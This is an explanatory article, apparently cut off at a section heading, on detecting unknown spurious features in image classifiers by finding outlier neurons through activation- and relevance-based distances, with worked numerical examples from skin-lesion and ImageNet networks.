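# Finding unknown spurious features by searching a trained network for outlier neurons and concepts

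## What is an unknown spurious feature, and why look for it inside the network?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "melanoma" or "benign". Most are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts a network to give right answers, regardless of how it reaches them, so the network can come to use any property of the pictures that helps predict the label.

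A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a spurious feature that the model relies on. Older papers call this reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. One way to find shortcuts that nobody suspected is to compare the internal units of a trained network, pick out the outliers, and look at what they respond to.

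### Rulers beside skin lesions

When doctors already believe that a skin lesion is cancerous, they often photograph it with a ruler to show its size. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) estimates that roughly 13% of the cancerous lesions and 5% of the benign ones in ISIC, a public archive of skin images, are pictured with some sort of measure. The networks in that paper learned to exploit this difference.

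The ruler is an artifact, a foreign element in the data. It carries information about the doctor's suspicion, not about the skin. That information disappears in a clinic where staff measure every lesion, or none. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for the marks that dermatologists draw on skin, which can have a medical meaning but have no causal effect on the outcome that the model predicts.

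It is less clear how much rulers matter on their own. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) labelled rulers and six other kinds of artifact by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a dermoscopic atlas, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. But *CAMEO* (2026) reports that Bissoto and colleagues found classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion was removed from the image. A network may well combine many weak cues, including rulers.

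### Neurons, activations and concepts

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron turns the input into one number, its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) counts the whole computation from the picture to that number as part of the neuron's function. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, a neuron is one channel. It scans the whole picture for a pattern and produces a map of values, which researchers reduce to a single number by taking the average or maximum.

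A neuron's concept is the pattern that a person would say it responds to. Neurons in early layers often respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to more abstract patterns. One neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns, and several neurons can share one pattern, so researchers also look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a ruler neuron in a skin-lesion network. Neuron 403 responds to measurement scale bars, and the network used that concept slightly more strongly for melanoma. The researchers found the neuron by comparing the network's neurons with a prepared list of concepts, which included rulers because earlier work had reported them.

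Once someone has thought of a feature, testing for it is fairly easy. For example, the test images in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) include photographs of the same lesion with and without a ruler, which was added electronically. An unknown spurious feature is one that nobody has thought of, so nobody makes such images for it.

### Relevance: how much a neuron contributed

A high activation shows that a neuron responded to something in the picture, but not that the response affected the diagnosis. To measure that effect, researchers compute the neuron's relevance, which is its contribution to one particular prediction. A common method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes in two passes. The network first processes the input as usual and produces an output score. The method then divides that score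 among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

Suppose three neurons feed the "melanoma" output of a small network. Each contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the output.

| Concept of the neuron | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragged border | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
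| Ruler | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the three neurons receive relevances of 3, 2 and 1. The ruler neuron has the highest activation of the three but accounts for only a third of the score. Its relevance of 2 now passes further down. If its activation of 4 came from a neuron for evenly spaced ticks, which contributed 3, and a neuron for straight edges, which contributed 1, then the tick neuron receives three quarters of the 2, or 1.5, and the edge neuron receives 0.5. A neuron that feeds several others adds up its shares from all of them. In general, for a neuron *j* with activation *a* and weights *w* to the neurons *k* in the layer above,

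$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} R_k$$

The denominator makes the shares from each upper neuron add up to one, which conserves the total relevance between layers, as *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) explains. In the example, the relevances in every layer sum to 6. Samek and colleagues add that conservation is exact only when the neurons have no bias terms, the constants that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. Practical versions of the rule also change the proportions, for instance by favoring positive contributions.

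The pixel scores form a heatmap of the parts of the picture that the prediction drew on. The scores of the intermediate neurons are just as useful for a search inside the network. The method is also fast. In a comparison by Samek and colleagues, it produced about 204 explanations a second on VGG-16, a standard image network, compared with about 6 for a popular gradient-based method. Speed matters because a search may need relevances for every image in a reference dataset, the inputs researchers use to measure how the neurons behave.

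### Why test accuracy gives no warning

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images that were not used in training. Those images usually come from the same collection as the training images, produced by the same doctors with the same habits. In the extreme case, if every malignant lesion in the test set had a ruler beside it and no benign lesion did, a network that detected only rulers would score 100%.

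*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the same mechanism. Validation and test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so accuracy stays high while developers choose and evaluate a model, but it can drop sharply on data where the correlation has changed. The paper's medical examples include a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, and networks that recognised cancer by the staining patterns of particular laboratories. It also notes that deep networks generally tend to prefer simple features over complex ones when both predict the label.

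### Why reading explanations one by one fails

Heatmaps can reveal that a network relies on rulers, but only if a person reading them one at a time opens an image that contains a ruler, asks for the explanation of the class that goes with it, and recognises the highlighted ruler as a problem. Rulers appear in 13% of the cancerous images, so someone who opens ten of these images at random has about a one in four chance of seeing no ruler. Heatmaps help even less with a feature that has no clear place or outline, such as a slight change in brightness.

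Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with models in which they had planted shortcuts. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They gave the training images of one class a spurious signal, which was a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They then added the signal to images that a model had not assigned to that class and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model spurious if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it switched in less than 10% for every signal and every class.

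They tried three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps from four methods, which did not include layer-wise relevance propagation. The second was concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The third was a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

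When the tag was present, the explanations did show it. On the hand X-rays, heatmaps from the spurious models had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The heatmaps also gave false alarms, since those from normal models, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the tag-only map.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who does not know the spurious signal by comparing spurious and normal models on images without it. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity between the two kinds of model's heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the heatmap methods and 0.75 with the fourth. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert a user to the problem. The evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion implies, because 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity on the scale the paper uses.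 The heatmaps from those three methods did differ, but the index cannot measure whether the difference would lead anyone to the tag. The result for concept activation is clearer, because scores for ordinary, non-spurious concepts showed no statistically detectable difference between spurious and normal models. A user therefore had to test the tag itself to find the problem.

In the paper's user study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who weren't warned about spurious signals gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who were warned, the median was 2 with concept activation and 3 with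 heatmaps or training images.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), testing whether explanations contain the information even if people cannot see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on 60 unseen models. Its accuracy from heatmaps was 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the second dataset, accuracy hardly dropped for images that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing wrong.

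So a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's behaviour. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 70 models with the shortcut it was meant to detect and 70 without it. An engineer who has one finished network and suspects no particular shortcut has no such models to train on, so the experiment does not solve the practical problem.

### The outlier hypothesis

Searching inside the network means a person has to inspect only a few neurons. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, often between a few hundred and two thousand, and a computer can compare every pair to find the outliers, even when no one knows what any of the neurons respond to.

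In a network trained to classify skin lesions, most neurons should serve that task and somewhat resemble one another, because they respond to related things such as borders, colours and skin textures. Large networks also tend to have several neurons for the same concept. A neuron that responds to something foreign to the task, such as a ruler, should differ from the rest. The search relies on this difference, though Bykov and colleagues only "hypothesize that such anomalies include representations that have learned spurious concepts". An "outlier" here is a neuron far from the others in its layer, not one of the very large activations that language-model researchers also call outliers.

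The hypothesis combines two claims, that shortcuts are unusual and that unusual neurons are shortcuts, and either can be false on its own. The search misses any shortcut that isn't unusual. Bykov and colleagues concede that this can happen with what may be called a dominant shortcut, which so many neurons carry that it looks normal. The search also raises false alarms when an unusual neuron isn't a shortcut. Some of the outliers Bykov and colleagues found had learned unique concepts that were relevant to the task, and Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual behaviour in a medical model can be clinically valid and merely rare. A neuron for an uncommon type of lesion could stand out as clearly as one for rulers, and it takes someone who knows the field to tell them apart.

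The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can inspect the outliers to see how many of them are shortcuts. But to learn how many shortcuts the search misses among the ordinary neurons, they have to plant a shortcut, or know of one from another source, and check whether the search finds it.

The two main ways to search are to cluster samples and to cluster neurons. The first groups inputs by how similar the explanations of their predictions are, so an outlier cluster is a set of pictures, perhaps all with a ruler in them. The second groups the units of a layer by how similar their activations or relevances are, which requires a measure of the distance between two neurons. Bykov and colleagues proposed the Extreme-Activation distance, which is based on how each neuron responds to the inputs that activate the other most strongly.

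## How can neurons be compared by what activates them?

The simplest way to compare two neurons is to run them on the same pictures and see whether their activations rise and fall together. With a reference dataset of 10,000 images, each neuron gets a list of 10,000 activations. If ρ is the correlation between two lists, the Pearson distance between the neurons is

$$d_P = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

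The Pearson distance is 0 for neurons whose activations are perfectly correlated, 0.71 for uncorrelated neurons and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. The Spearman distance uses the same formula but correlates the ranks of the activations, so a few extreme values have less influence. The Minkowski distance adds up the differences between the two neurons' activations on each image.

These distances draw on every picture in the dataset, including the many that contain nothing either neuron responds to. They are also hard to explain, because what makes two neurons similar is spread over thousands of pictures. In DORA (Data-agnOstic Representation Analysis), Bykov and colleagues compare neurons using the few dozen pictures that activate each one most. They published the journal version in 2023.

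### Choosing the inputs

The natural version of the method takes its inputs from a reference dataset. Bykov and colleagues split the dataset into *n* blocks of *d* images and, for each neuron, take the image with the highest activation in each block. In their main tests, *n* was 50 and *d* was 200, so each neuron had 50 maximally activating images chosen from 10,000.

Researchers more often take the images from the whole dataset that activate a neuron most, but this can mislead. ResNet18 is a standard image network, often trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its output layer has one neuron per class. Out of 50,000 images, the one that most activated the neuron for Siberian huskies came from the class "dogsled", so someone who looked only at that image might conclude that the neuron responds to sleds. Taking one image from each of many blocks gives a more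 varied sample.

The block size sets how extreme the inputs are, which matters for rare artifacts. If one image in 1,000 has a watermark, a block of 200 images has an 18% chance of containing one. Only about 9 of the 50 inputs for a watermark neuron would then contain a watermark, and the other 41 would show whatever else activates it. Blocks of 1,000 images raise the chance to 63%, but 50 blocks of that size require 50,000 images.

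### From responses to a distance

The next step is to see how each neuron responds to the inputs chosen for the others. Let μ with upper index *i* and lower index *j* stand for the average activation of neuron *j* on the maximally activating inputs of neuron *i*. Two neurons have four such averages between them, which form two vectors:

$$r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_i^i \\ \mu_j^i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_i^j \\ \mu_j^j \end{pmatrix}$$

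Bykov and colleagues call these representation activation vectors. The left one holds the responses of both neurons to the inputs of *i*, and the right one their responses to the inputs of *j*. The pairwise Extreme-Activation distance depends only on the angle between them:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}$$

For example, let neuron *i* respond to the straight edge of a ruler and neuron *j* to its tick marks. On the pictures chosen for *i*, the two neurons have average activations of 4 and 3.5. On the pictures chosen for *j*, they have 3.6 and 4.2. (The units are standard deviations above each neuron's mean, because the method first rescales every neuron's activations on the reference dataset.) The cosine of the angle between (4, 3.5) and (3.6, 4.2) is

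$$\frac{4 \times 3.6 + 3.5 \times 4.2}{5.32 \times 5.53} \approx 0.99$$

and the distance is about 0.07. If each neuron responded only to its own pictures, the vectors would be at right angles and the distance would be 0.71.

Real networks behave much like this. In ResNet18, the vectors for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", two similar breeds, point in almost the same direction, while those for "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier" are at right angles. A person can also look at the input images to see why the distance between two outputs is small. For example, the outputs for "zebra" and "lionfish" activate strongly on each other's inputs because both animals have black and white stripes.

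The layer-wise version of the distance uses a longer vector for *i*, which records how every neuron in the layer, rather than just two, responds to the inputs of *i*. It then compares the vectors of *i* and *j* with the same formula. An invented layer of four neurons shows the difference. Each row gives the average responses to the inputs chosen for one neuron.

| Inputs chosen for | Ruler neuron | Border neuron | Colour neuron | Texture neuron |
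|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Texture | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The border and colour neurons do not respond to each other's inputs, so their pairwise distance is 0.71, as large as the distance from either of them to the ruler neuron. But the inputs of both also activate the texture neuron, so the cosine between their full rows is 9/25, or 0.36, which gives a layer-wise distance of 0.57. The ruler neuron stays at 0.71 from every other neuron. The layer-wise distance therefore helps an outlier search, because it brings neurons that serve different parts of the same task closer together without bringing them closer to a neuron for something foreign to the task.

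The natural distance takes little computation. One pass over the 10,000 images gives every neuron's activation on every image, which is enough to select the inputs and compute the vectors. However, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge, the distance leaves out whatever activates a neuron only moderately or suppresses it. Averaging also mixes together the unrelated patterns that some neurons respond to.

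### Making inputs when there is no dataset

A search through existing pictures can only find what those pictures contain. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, has a neuron for Star Wars. OpenAI did not release the training pictures, and ImageNet has no images from the films, so the ImageNet pictures that activate this neuron most give a wrong idea of its concept. The search would also miss an artifact that is in the training data but not in the reference dataset.

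The synthetic version of DORA avoids this by generating the inputs with feature visualization. Feature visualization starts with an image of random noise and computes how a small change to each part would change the neuron's activation. It then changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps hundreds of times.

Without further constraints, optimizing an image to activate a neuron produces mostly noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network. They do not fully understand the cause, but think it lies partly in the layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradients used to change the image.

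Their two main remedies are to describe the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which keeps fine patterns from dominating, and to transform the image at random before every step. Each transformation shifts the image by up to about 16 pixels, rotates it by up to about 5 degrees and rescales it by up to about 5%. A pattern that works only at one exact position then no longer activates the neuron reliably, while a recognisable shape still does. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image, whereas Bykov and colleagues used the same approach with 500 steps in their main tests.

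*Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses this recipe, but to visualize directions in a layer instead of single neurons. *SALVE* (2025) uses a similar method that also penalizes large pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. But *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases. For instance, a constraint against fine detail could hide a neuron's response to fine detail.

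A single synthetic image may also show only one kind of input that activates a neuron. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to many kinds of ball, which they saw only when they generated several images at once and optimized them to differ. Bykov and colleagues instead start the optimization from several random points, three per neuron in their main tests. When they varied the settings, adding images made little difference compared with adding optimization steps.

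The synthetic Extreme-Activation distance uses these images instead of the natural ones. The formulas stay the same, except that they use raw activations, because rescaling a neuron's activations requires their mean and standard deviation on a dataset, and here there is none. Using raw activations makes the distance sensitive to the neurons' baselines. For example, if two neurons respond only to their own inputs, with vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), their distance is 0.71. Adding 10 to every activation changes the vectors to (14, 10) and (10, 14) and reduces the distance to 0.16, even though the neurons are no more similar in what they respond to.

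Bykov and colleagues checked how much this matters by computing both distances for all pairs of ResNet18's 1,000 outputs. The distances agreed best when the synthetic images got more optimization steps and the natural images came from larger blocks, which made both kinds of input more extreme. They conclude that the angles are largely preserved. However, the synthetic version needs far more computing. A layer of 512 neurons, with five images per neuron and 500 steps per image, takes 1.28 million optimization steps.

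### Does a network process synthetic images normally?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give reasons to doubt that synthetic images show how a network handles real ones. They made synthetic images for the output classes of Inception-V1, another ImageNet network. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations for a synthetic image, such as the one for "cat", were to those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

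Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a real cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This is only limited evidence against DORA, because DORA compares neurons within one layer, usually near the end of the network, where the similarity was higher. Geirhos and colleagues also tested images made for output neurons, so they did not measure whether a synthetic image for a hidden neuron activates the same neighbours as that neuron's natural inputs. The angle comparison by Bykov and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, but it too covers only output neurons, in one network. There is little evidence for hidden neurons, where the search for shortcuts takes place.

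Deliberate tampering is a more serious problem. Geirhos and colleagues modified one layer of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, so that all 512 of its neurons produced nearly the same synthetic image. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not change. In such a layer, the layer-wise vectors would be almost identical and the distances between them close to zero, so a developer could use this method to hide a shortcut from an outside auditor who ran the synthetic search. Natural inputs are only a partial defence. Geirhos and colleagues note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

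### Picking out the outliers

Once we know the distance between every pair of neurons, we need a rule for deciding which neurons are outliers. A fixed distance cut-off works badly when some groups of neurons are more tightly packed than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a single point just outside the tight one. That point is closer to the tight cluster than the members of the loose cluster are to each other, so any cut-off that flags it will also flag ordinary members of the loose cluster.

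Their solution, the Local Outlier Factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. It needs only distances, so it suits neurons, which have no natural coordinates. The user sets the number of neighbours, *k*. The *k*-distance of a point *o* is the distance from *o* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance of a point *p* from *o* is then

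$$\text{reach}_k(p,o) = \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\ d(p,o)\}$$

This is the ordinary distance unless *p* is very close to *o*, in which case the *k*-distance replaces it and smooths out small chance differences. The local density of *p* is the inverse of its average reachability distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, which form the set *N*:

$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$

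The factor itself is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of *p*:

$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

Points deep inside a cluster score about 1, because their surroundings are as dense as their neighbours'. Isolated points score higher. The documentation for *sklearn.neighbors.LocalOutlierFactor*, in the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with four points on a line, at −1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 101.1, and *k* set to 2. The last point is 100.8 and 100.9 away from its two nearest neighbours, so its density is about 1/100.85, or 0.0099. Those neighbours have densities of 0.74 and 0.71. Dividing their average density by 0.0099 gives a factor of about 73. The other three points score between 0.98 and 1.04.

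Breunig and colleagues advise setting *k* to at least 10, because scores fluctuate by chance at lower values. They found that 10 to 20 worked well on most of their data. Bykov and colleagues used 20, the default in scikit-learn, in their searches.

The choice of *k* also limits how large a group of similar points can be and still stand out. Breunig and colleagues put groups of 10, 35 and 500 points in one dataset. The group of 10 had high scores for *k* between 10 and 35, but the group of 35 became outliers only when *k* reached 45. With *k* at 20, a handful of ruler neurons can therefore stand out together, but if 40 neurons respond to rulers in much the same way, each has 20 near neighbours among them and scores about 1.

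The factor only ranks neurons. To turn the ranking into a list, the user chooses a contamination setting, which fixes the share of neurons to flag. Bykov and colleagues mostly used 1%, which flags 13 neurons in a layer of 1,280, whether the layer has no shortcuts or 50. The setting should therefore be chosen by how many neurons a person is willing to inspect. scikit-learn also has an automatic setting that flags only neurons with scores above 1.5, so it may flag none.

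### A map of the layer

Bykov and colleagues also draw the layer as a map with one dot per neuron. They use UMAP, an algorithm that places points close together on a plane if the distance between them is small in the original data. On a map of ResNet18's 1,000 outputs, coloured by broad category, related classes form clusters.

The map is for the person inspecting the results, since the outlier detectors work from the distances themselves. Someone with a list of flagged neurons can use the map to see whether a neuron stands alone or sits at the edge of a group, then check the neurons around it. This can uncover neurons that respond to the same artifact but fell just short of the threshold. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances among hundreds of neurons, so the positions are only a guide to where to look.

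### Do the distances match human ideas of similarity?

The concept that a hidden neuron represents is usually uncertain, but an output neuron should respond to its class. Bykov and colleagues therefore tested the distances on output neurons to see whether classes with similar meanings also have similar neurons.

They measured similarity of meaning in four ways. Three use WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. Two of these depend on the number of steps between two words in the tree, and the third depends on how far down the tree their closest common ancestor lies. The fourth measure uses Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors learned from text. The Mantel test then gives the correlation between two complete tables of distances, one for the neurons and one for the words.

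The test covered eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The table gives the mean correlation over the networks and the four measures of meaning.

| Distance between neurons | ImageNet networks | CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Extreme-Activation, natural, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
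| Extreme-Activation, natural, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Extreme-Activation, synthetic, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Extreme-Activation, synthetic, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The layer-wise natural distance had the highest correlation on all 16 networks. Bykov and colleagues had tuned its settings for agreement with the same four measures. This gives it some advantage over the Pearson distance, which has no settings to tune. But they tuned it on a single network, so the tuning probably does not explain its lead on the other 15.

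The synthetic distance did less well, although Bykov and colleagues describe it as on par with the distances that use data. The Pearson distance beat the layer-wise version of the synthetic distance on 14 of the 16 networks, and the correlation was only 0.16 on one of them, ShuffleNetV2. The natural version is the better choice when suitable images are available.

A perfect correlation with WordNet would not be desirable, because things with similar names can look different, and a network may group classes in a sensible way that WordNet does not. Differences from WordNet can also be informative. In ResNet18, the outputs for "broom" and "safe" are close together because both respond to watermarks, although the objects have little in common.

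### Can the distances find ten odd outputs among 210?

A distance that matches human judgement on average may still fail to pick out a few unusual neurons. To test this, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and MNIST together. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of photographs, while MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits, white on black. They then tried to find the ten digit outputs among all 210 using only the distances between outputs.

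They tried five outlier detectors: the Local Outlier Factor, an angle-based detector, feature bagging (which combines detectors that each use only some of the data's dimensions), isolation forest (which flags points that a few random cuts separate from the rest), and a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the bulk of the data). The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen digit output ranks as more unusual than a randomly chosen photograph output. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

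| Detector | Pearson | Natural, pairwise | Natural, layer-wise | Synthetic, pairwise | Synthetic, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class support vector machine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
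| Mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On average, the pairwise Extreme-Activation distances did best, scoring 0.90 for the natural version and 0.89 for the synthetic one. The Minkowski and Pearson distances both scored 0.80, and the Spearman distance scored 0.71. But the choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of distance. With the Pearson distance, the one-class support vector machine found the digits perfectly, while the Local Outlier Factor did hardly better than guessing. With the layer-wise natural distance, the Local Outlier Factor did better, scoring 0.96 against 0.67 for the support vector machine.

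No detector was reliable across all the distances. This is a problem in practice because someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no correct answers to help them choose a good combination of detector and distance. When Bykov and colleagues later searched ResNet18 for real artifacts, they combined the Local Outlier Factor with the layer-wise synthetic distance. That combination had scored 0.87 here, while the same detector had scored 1.00 with the pairwise synthetic distance.

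The scores also come from a single trained network. Bykov and colleagues averaged over 100 repetitions of the outlier detection but did not repeat the training, so the repetitions don't measure how much the results would vary from one network to another.

Digits are also an easier target than shortcuts. They are labelled classes, so training gave each digit its own output neuron. Rulers have no label, and a network that relies on them may spread the concept over several hidden neurons that also respond to skin. In addition, MNIST digits appear alone on a black background, whereas a ruler appears next to a lesion. The natural inputs that most activate a ruler neuron will therefore contain lesions too. The lesions activate the layer's ordinary neurons, which brings the ruler neuron closer to them.

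## How can neurons be compared by how the model uses them?

Neurons that respond to the same pictures can have opposite effects on a prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) grouped the neurons in a late layer of a VGG-16 network by how similarly they activated. One group responded to buttons and small tiles. In that group, neurons 7 and 94 responded to round buttons, and neuron 357 to keyboard keys. All three activated on a picture of a remote control, but the round-button neurons raised the score for "remote control" while neuron 357 lowered it. On a picture of a laptop, the effects were almost reversed. Neuron 446 also activated on both pictures but contributed little or nothing to either prediction. It mattered mainly for the class "typewriter keyboard".

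A distance based on activations groups these four neurons together, while one based on relevances separates them. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) uses relevance in a repeated cycle of finding suspicious behaviour, labelling and locating the artifact behind it, correcting the model, and evaluating it again. In that version, a person looks through the network's concepts to find the suspicious ones. The 2025 extension by Pahde and colleagues describes how to cluster the neurons first, so that the person can start with the outliers.

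### From a table of relevances to a list of neurons

The search uses pictures of one class, such as melanoma. For each picture, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the melanoma score among the neurons of the chosen layer. In a convolutional network, each neuron gets a relevance value for each position in the picture, and Pahde and colleagues keep the largest. This gives a table with one row per picture and one column per neuron.

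Here is an invented table for six pictures of melanomas. Only the last two pictures contain a ruler.

| Picture | Border neuron (A) | Colour neuron (B) | Ruler neuron (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The next step is to compare the columns by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|} = \frac{91}{10 \times 9.54} \approx 0.95, \qquad \cos(A,S) = \frac{48}{10 \times 8.49} \approx 0.57$$

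The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The border and colour neurons are only 0.05 apart, while the ruler neuron is 0.43 from the border neuron and 0.48 from the colour neuron. The ruler neuron stands out because the network uses it in only some of the pictures but uses the other two in all of them.

Ordinary correlation would not work here because it first subtracts each column's mean, which removes the steady contribution that the border and colour neurons share. Only their small variations remain, and these have a correlation of −0.30. The border and ruler neurons have a correlation of 0, so they would count as the closest pair among the three neurons.

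The cosine ignores the size of a neuron's contributions. If the ruler neuron contributed 0.06 to each of the last two pictures instead of 6, it would be just as far from the other neurons, although it would hardly affect the diagnosis. A neuron that mainly serves another class, as neuron 446 does, may also make small, irregular contributions that set it apart. It therefore helps to check an outlier's total relevance before investigating it.

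A layer of 1,024 neurons has more than half a million pairwise distances. Pahde and colleagues reduce them to a map with UMAP or t-SNE, an older algorithm with the same purpose. A person or an outlier detector such as the Local Outlier Factor then searches the map for isolated points or small separate groups. Unlike in DORA, the detector works on the map, so an apparent outlier is worth checking against the original distances.

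### Detection and use

A neuron's activation depends on the picture and the layers below the neuron. The neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above, which determine what happens to the activation, and on the class whose score is being explained.

Replacing activation with relevance can therefore change which neurons stand out. Suppose the ruler neuron in the table responds to any straight line, including hairs and creases in the skin, but the next layer uses its response only when there are tick marks too. Its activations on the six pictures might be 4, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 5. If the border neuron's activations equal its relevances, the cosine between the two neurons' activations is 0.99, and a search by activation would miss the ruler neuron. A search by relevance would find it, because its relevances are still 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6.

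Conversely, a neuron that responds to hair in two of the six pictures would stand out by activation even if the network never used it for the diagnosis. In that case, its relevance column would contain only zeros and its cosine would be undefined, so the neuron would drop out of a search by relevance. This helps when looking for shortcuts, since a shortcut is by definition a feature that the model relies on.

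Pahde and colleagues ran DORA and the relevance search on the same layer of a skin-lesion network. Both searches found neurons for rulers. Among the other outliers the paper highlights, DORA found neurons for white hair and the relevance search found neurons for a bluish tint, so the two searches can complement each other.

Relevance has a further advantage in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Neurons in the last layer of these networks can have negative as well as positive activations, so a large value does not simply mean that a concept is strongly present. Relevance still has a clear meaning, as a contribution for or against a class, but it is harder to compute. Pahde and colleagues note that transformers lack reliable methods for passing relevance backwards through the layers, and they switched to a different method to locate artifacts in the picture.

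Any error in the attribution method carries over into the distances. The search also needs real pictures of the class, whereas DORA can generate its own inputs. The computation is fast. At the speed Samek and colleagues measured on VGG-16, computing relevances for 10,000 pictures would take less than a minute.

### Why the search covers one class at a time

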